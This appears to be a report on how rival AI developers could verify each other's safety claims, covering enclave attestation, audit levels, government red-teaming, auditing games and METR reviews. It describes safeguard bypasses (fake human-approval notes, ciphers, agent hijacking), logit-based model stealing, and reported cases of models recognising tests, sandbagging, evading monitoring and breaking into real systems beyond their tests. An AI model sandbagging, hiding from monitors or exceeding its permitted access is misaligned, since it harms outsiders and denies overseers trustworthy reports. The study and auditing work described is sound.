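The inspector sees only the totals. A genuine warhead gives 1,000 everywhere, which the inspector could have predicted without any warhead, so the result reveals nothing about the design. A count of 1,000 typically varies randomly by about 32, its square root, so the fake's 1,300 stands out clearly. The random variation also reveals nothing about the design, because it is the same as it would be with nothing in the beam.

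The host could try to cheat by preparing detectors with 400, 500 and 300 bubbles to match the fake. To prevent this, the host must supply one set of detectors for the fake and one for the genuine warhead, and the inspector decides at random which set to use on each. Half the time, the inspector chooses the pairing the host wanted, and the fake passes. The other half, detector 2 shows 700 bubbles behind the genuine warhead and 1,300 behind the fake. After ten rounds with new detectors, the host's chance of going undetected is one in 1,024. Failed cheating also reveals something about the warhead's design, which gives the host another reason to be honest. The inspector's random choice serves the same purpose as the random list *r* in a proof about an AI model.

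Philippe and colleagues tried the method at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory with seven detectors and two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel in place of warheads. The total was 1,191 bubbles per detector. An identical arrangement of cubes passed. The test easily detected a mirror image of the arrangement and versions with one steel cube added or removed. Replacing a steel cube with an aluminium one was harder to detect. An identical object would produce a result as far off as that replacement did about 1.3 per cent of the time, so the team recommended a stricter criterion or repeated tests for differences that small.

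Hecla and Danagoulian (2017), in *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena*, proposed a version that identifies isotopes by how they absorb neutrons. In their simulations, it revealed nothing about the weapon and readily detected fakes. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) notes that physical methods like these often need specialised hardware and allow only a limited number of one-time measurements.

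The detectors in the Princeton experiment contain no electronics, so the host cannot reprogram them and the inspector cannot bug them. The inspector can also take a random sample home to test. AI developers have no sealed processor that simple. They could still use random selection by buying a batch of machines, letting B choose one for the test and giving B the rest to take apart. That would help against a rigged machine but not against a flaw in every chip of that type.

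### A correct run of a poor test

A warhead inspector only needs to know that an object matches a genuine warhead. Cryptography can similarly prove that one AI model is the same as another, but B wants to know whether A's model is safe. No inspector has a reference model that everyone already knows is safe, so B has to rely on the test.

The enclave would still sign a perfect score if refusing B's questions about pathogens was too easy, if the model recognised the test and behaved unusually well, or if the grader mistook a dangerous answer for a harmless one.

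Enclaves also limit what B can test. A program that cannot send data out of the enclave cannot browse the web or attack a real network, so a test of hacking ability would have to run on a simulated network inside it. For some of the most worrying abilities, the easiest test to attest may therefore be less realistic than one B could run through an ordinary account.

The CCM had the same kind of problem. On days when the key made all five rotors repeat, messages would have been in danger even with a true, signed proof that the machine had followed its design.

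## What audited access adds and why rivals refuse it

A rival can use a signed score to confirm that the agreed test ran on the agreed model. The score doesn't show whether the developer ran other tests and left them out, whether the model has already misbehaved inside the company, or whether a manager overruled a warning. To find out, somebody has to read the developer's records and question its staff. In 2026 Anthropic let outside reviewers do some of this, but no leading developer appears to have let a competitor do it.

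### What a reviewer can learn at each level

In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argued against relying on a model's outputs alone, at a time when most outside testers had little else. A reviewer with the weights can calculate which small changes to a prompt would push the model towards a forbidden reply, instead of guessing. The reviewer can also retrain the model briefly, which can bring out hidden abilities. The weights don't show how the company behaved, so Casper and colleagues also wanted reviewers to see documents, code and internal test results.

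| What the reviewer sees | A question it can help answer | Why the answer may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Will the model give this help when asked in this way? | The model may recognise the test, or nobody may think of the right prompt |
| Activations and weights | Does the model hide an ability, or behave well only when tested? | Researchers understand only part of what they see |
| Training records | Did the developer train the model on the test questions? | The records may be incomplete |
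| Incident logs | What has the model done in real use, and how soon did anyone notice? | Logs contain only what the monitoring recorded |
| Staff | Who approved the release, and what did they know? | Employees may not know, or may protect the company |

Activations are the numbers a model computes as it turns a prompt into a reply. In September 2025, Anthropic's researchers found patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations that were associated with recognising a test. When they suppressed those patterns, the model behaved somewhat worse in some tests. A rival with an ordinary account could have suspected that the model behaved better when it recognised a test, but could not have run the experiment, which requires reading and changing the activations.

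Anthropic had tried to measure the value of fuller access that March. Its researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, which was to get high scores from the automatic scorer used in training by exploiting the scorer's known quirks. Four teams then tried to identify the goal. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it, but the team limited to outputs did not. The experiment tested only one model, and only one team lacked the extra access. The training data also included documents about the scorer's quirks, so the successful teams may have benefited more from the data than from the weights.

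The British government's AI Security Institute reported a less encouraging result in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). One group built five models, some of which were sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose. A second group had access to the weights but still could not reliably tell which ones these were. Output tests failed when a model imitated a weaker one well, and activations were more helpful but still unreliable. Retraining on a single correct demonstration consistently restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

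### What the government institutes found

The British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025. The companies described the work that September.

CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a browser and other software for its user, and found two security holes. OpenAI's engineers at first thought the holes were harmless because of other protections. CAISI combined the holes with text that hijacks the agent, and the resulting attack succeeded about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

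The British institute studied OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. It had early versions of the safeguards, models without the usual training to refuse, and the written reasoning of the system that screens for dangerous requests. It could also switch off individual protections. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

Anthropic gave both institutes an unprotected model and protected versions of it, along with the scores its filters assigned to each message. With the scores, testers can learn more from each attempt than whether a filter blocked it. If rewording a request lowers its danger score from 0.95 to 0.80, the tester knows to continue in that direction. The institutes got past the filters by using false notes that said a human had already approved the request and by disguising harmful messages with ciphers. One attack worked so generally that Anthropic redesigned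 the safeguard instead of patching it.

Both companies attributed some of these findings to deeper access. That is plausible, but neither company asked equally skilled testers to try without it, and the institutes' expertise would have helped at any level of access. The results are still more impressive than those of OpenAI and Anthropic's exchange the same summer, which produced no serious fault that either company publicly described as new to it.

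Deeper testing can also do harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off, and AISI had deliberately left internet access on. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI learned something about the model that a tester facing the commercial safeguards might have missed, but some of the harm fell on outsiders. AISI no longer leaves internet access on as standard.

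### Four levels of audit

The main current proposal for grading audits comes from AVERI, the institute that took part in the Google pilot. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, launched the institute in January 2026, according to Kahn's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four AI Assurance Levels, each of which includes the access of the levels below it.

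| Level | Time and access | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; outputs and written reasoning from several versions, with filters on or off | Any intentional concealment; models the company did not mention |
| 2, moderate | At least several months; some model internals, samples of training logs, incident records and staff interviews | A long-running deception; problems in areas the auditors did not sample |
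| 3, high | Several years; all models, training data and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections and hardware taken apart | Entirely new methods of evasion |

An auditor at level 1 might conclude after three weeks of testing that they had found no evidence that a model can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. At level 2, the auditor would rerun some of the company's own tests to see whether the company had reported only the favourable results, and would check that the audited model was the one customers receive. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible when Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026. They thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027 if large investments began soon.

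Level 2 would catch a careless company but probably not satisfy a competitor, because it assumes that the company is not actively deceiving the auditors. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026), in a published conversation, call this the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose software detected emissions tests and made its engines run cleaner during them. Brundage and colleagues concede that a very sceptical party would not rely even on level 3 when the stakes were very high. Two companies that each suspected the other of breaking an agreement to slow down would be in roughly that position. Level 4, which Brundage and colleagues compare to verifying arms treaties, is meant for uses such as checking an agreement between the United States and China.

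Audits cost little compared with the value of the secrets involved. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. The upper levels could cost several million a year. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold in California's law, $1 million is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. The price is therefore unlikely to be why a company refuses a level 2 audit.

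### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has repeatedly reviewed Anthropic's assessments of its models' dangers, sometimes using versions the public cannot read. One of these, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), considers whether misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, could lead to catastrophe. Its argument rests partly on the claims that Anthropic's models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm.

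Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's judgement on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk had been low in July, as Anthropic said, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

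The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and they led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A competitor who read the public report carefully would therefore have overestimated the monitoring, even if every sentence in the report was true. Anthropic may have had good reason to withhold the examples, since describing how a model escaped notice could teach someone to do it again, but the competitor would have got the wrong impression either way.

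METR needed strikingly little access to reach this view. The reviewers had a longer document than the public did, but they had no model weights or logs for the review and did not work inside the company. But they agreed with Anthropic based on what the models could not do in July, and abilities change with each new model. A company deciding in December whether to match a competitor's restraint would need a newer review.

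Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers say they made minor wording changes and some clarifications and improvements of method during Anthropic's publication check, but changed none of their conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but when a company has a veto, readers can't know how many critical reviews it has suppressed.

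METR had already shown that a reviewer can accept a company's conclusion while rejecting its evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. Anthropic's evidence included a staff survey, which METR criticized for its small sample, the framing of its questions, and the counting of one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but agreed because its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating a key field supported it. Anthropic was expected to revise the report, so the outside review seems to have improved the evidence as well as tested it.

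### More access, more redactions

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and offices and have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic gave up its veto over the findings, but it can still require METR to remove information in categories agreed beforehand, and it decides what falls within them.

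The first results came out on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed an early-warning threshold by then. The reviewers had a private version of the report and a large amount of other internal data from Anthropic.

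A companion assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could list the important evidence it could not discuss and say whether its findings depended on that evidence.

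These redactions make it especially hard for rivals to rely on an auditor, because Anthropic made them to keep evidence from rivals. Less access had meant fewer redactions. In the pilot review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR (2025) found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked, and Anthropic removed nothing from the October 2026 review. Once METR could see internal data, it had much more to report that a competitor could use. METR's judgement was probably better informed, but competitors had to take more of it on trust.

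Preparing for an audit can reveal problems before the auditor reads anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a set that its search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, examined 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no others as serious.

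Nobody outside Anthropic could have found the January incident by sending prompts to the released model. Incident logs also contain details that a count of incidents omits. A June progress report from METR (2026) charted incidents by how far an agent had knowingly exceeded its instructions and how deceptive it had been. To place an incident on that chart, a reviewer needs to know what the agent did and preferably what it wrote while deciding.

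### What a developer risks by opening up

The Americans were unwilling to release the ECM partly because they would have lost control over who held the machine and who knew its details. AI developers have similar worries, some of which are well founded even when the reviewer is honest.

A company learns from its training runs, at great expense, which data, methods and settings work. A reviewer who reads the training records may learn in an afternoon what took the company a year, and could use that knowledge in their next job. A competitor's employees should almost never have this access. The risk is smaller with an independent reviewer, but Brundage and colleagues still recommend waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry in either direction.

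Even level 1 access can expose part of a model. Brundage and colleagues include logits in this level, which are the scores a language model gives every token in its vocabulary when choosing the next one. The model computes them by multiplying an internal list of *h* numbers by a fixed table, so every list of scores is a combination of the table's *h* columns. If *h* is 4,096, a tester can collect at most 4,096 independent lists, and any further list will be a combination of those. A tester who collects enough lists can therefore count the independent ones to learn *h*, which indicates the size of the model. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, and colleagues went further in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). For less than $20, they recovered the final table of two older OpenAI models, apart from an unavoidable ambiguity in how it is written. OpenAI and Google changed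 their services in response.

A rival can also copy a model's behaviour by training on its replies, a practice known as distillation. In 2023 Stanford researchers collected 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model for less than $500 and used them to train a much smaller model to follow instructions. Anthropic's 2025 comparison of models' values used more than 300,000 queries, nearly six times as many, so a large safety test could also serve as training data. But imitation on that scale copies a model's style better than its knowledge. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A safety test of 300,000 queries would produce less than 2 per cent of that number.

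Distillation is therefore a poor reason to refuse a safety test of a model that anyone can pay to use, though it is a better reason to refuse access to an unreleased model or to the full written reasoning that developers often hide from customers. A developer could also limit the number of queries or have the tester destroy the replies after grading them.

Some information is dangerous in anyone's hands. A model without its refusal training may answer questions about pathogens that the commercial model would refuse, and a list of working jailbreaks could help criminals until the developer fixes them. An Oxford-led paper by Bucknall and colleagues assesses cooperation between rivals by whether it would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner an opportunity to do harm. By those standards, sharing detailed tests for biological weapons would be much riskier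 than sharing incident reports, because writing good test questions requires knowing how someone might make such a weapon.

Reviewers are also targets for thieves. In August METR (2026) disclosed two attacks on its systems. In March someone stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody saw sensitive information in either case, but it considers both near misses. An organisation that holds secrets from several leading developers would be a better target than any of them unless its security was at least as good.

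### What competition law permits

Antitrust law gives American companies a further reason for caution. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially strict about agreements on price or supply. Sending a competitor a jailbreak so that it can fix its own model is unlikely to be a problem. An agreement by two leading developers to delay their next models for three months is much closer to an agreement to restrict supply, whatever its purpose. The two would also need to exchange release dates and computing plans to check each other's compliance, and competition authorities are wary of such exchanges.

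In 2000 the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department published guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which said the agencies would not normally challenge a joint project if its members had no more than 20 per cent of the market. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 and began a review of possible replacements in 2026. A separate law offers limited protection to joint research and standard-setting. If participants notify the government, a court that finds against them can award only actual damages instead of three times that amount, but notification does not make an illegal agreement legal.

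The Frontier Model Forum shows how much companies are willing to exchange despite the uncertainty. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 the Forum announced an agreement that lets members exchange information about vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to access models without authorisation, and capabilities that could cause serious harm. Members do not have to open their weights or training records to one another. The 2026 exchange about model copying was of the same kind.

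Private exchanges about a company's own safety practices are harder. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says it is "very tough socially and legally" for competitors to share detailed information privately, and that attempts to set up a programme for laboratories to exchange evidence have been very difficult. Cotra has worked on METR's investigations and often speaks to researchers at AI companies. Those researchers learn about competitors mostly from published papers and risk reports, which seldom contain enough detail for them to try the same method on their own models.

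### A reviewer between the rivals

A neutral reviewer could see the model and the records, then tell a competitor only its conclusions. Companies considering a merger already do something similar with "clean teams", whose members study both firms' confidential figures and pass on summaries. This might also reduce the antitrust problem, because the reviewer could check that each company was keeping its promises without revealing either's release plans to the other.

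Part of this already exists. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR assessed the risk that AI agents inside these companies might run without authorisation, and said it had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted otherwise. A competitor benefits from having one organisation examine all four companies, because differences in the results can't be due to different reviewers, but that organisation also accumulates secrets from all four.

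A competitor who receives only a conclusion has to judge the reviewer. In the earlier example, a clean result from a thorough test lowered the chance that a model was dangerous from 20 per cent to about 2 per cent. Suppose a good review is equally reliable, but the competitor thinks there is one chance in five that the reviewer is too close to the company and would approve anything. The chance that a dangerous model passes rises from 0.10 to

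0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28,

and the chance that an approved model is dangerous becomes 0.056 / (0.056 + 0.80), or about 6.5 per cent. A moderate doubt about the reviewer more than doubles the risk that remains after a favourable report.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) raises stronger doubts, arguing that METR is too small, has no authority that Anthropic cannot withdraw, and lacks the independence that the law requires of a financial auditor. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Anthropic's own comparison is to a resident bank examiner, who does not need the bank's permission to stay, so the criticism of METR's authority is fair. METR's reviews found fault with Anthropic's evidence in both May and October, which counts against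 the charge that METR is too friendly. A competitor could still worry that METR had avoided looking for some problems out of politeness.

Payment is another possible source of bias. METR says it does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free access to models and computing credits. According to The Decoder, AVERI had raised $7.5 million when it launched, including donations from employees of leading AI companies. Brundage says these donors want more accountability. That may well be true, but the companies' competitors might prefer a different source of money. Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the audited company to pay level 3 auditors. Two rivals could also pay equal shares into a common fund and choose the reviewer together, so that neither could dismiss the reviewer alone.

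Brundage and colleagues would have a separate body check the auditors. They look to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals, and suggest a non-profit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Cotra would rely more on publication. If reviewers publish their evidence and methods, outside scientists can check whether the conclusions follow, and a company will find it harder to get away with hiring a lenient reviewer. Publication worked reasonably well for METR's October review, but Anthropic's redactions in November removed much of what outside scientists would have needed to do this.

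The two approaches could support each other. Members of an oversight body could read the full evidence in private and publish a judgement of the reviewer's work, while the reviewer published everything else. The members would need to know the subject well. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, has said that reviewers need expertise suited to the system and that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. She also pointed out that the software around a model can make a weak model outperform a strong one, so a reviewer who examines only the model may misjudge the product.

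The reviewer's conclusion can be sensitive too. A precise public estimate of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research would show competitors how quickly Anthropic is likely to advance. If the reviewer says only that the risk is "low", competitors learn less about Anthropic's progress but also have less reason to rely on the result. The rivals could agree in advance on a few questions that matter to their own decisions, such as whether the model on sale is the one the reviewer examined and whether the company has trained any larger model it did not report. They could also require the reviewer to say whether any answer rests on evidence it cannot reveal, as METR did in November, so that competitors could give that answer less weight without seeing the evidence.

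### What the law requires

The California law requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, but not to use them. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, similarly relies on published safety plans and incident reports and does not require independent audits. Both laws help a competitor find out that a company has done no outside testing, but they give little help in judging the testing it has done.

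The European Union's AI Act goes further for the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. It may evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means, and can fine a developer that refuses. A voluntary code of practice that several leading developers have signed also calls for independent outside evaluation in many cases.

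Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged in 2026 to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic. Anthropic has also promised to propose by 15 December how governments could support evaluators who work inside developers, including their funding, access and independence.

None of these measures gives one developer the right to examine another's model or read an auditor's full report. The European rules require officials to protect trade secrets, so even where the Commission can demand access to a model, competitors would have to rely on the findings the Commission chose to publish.
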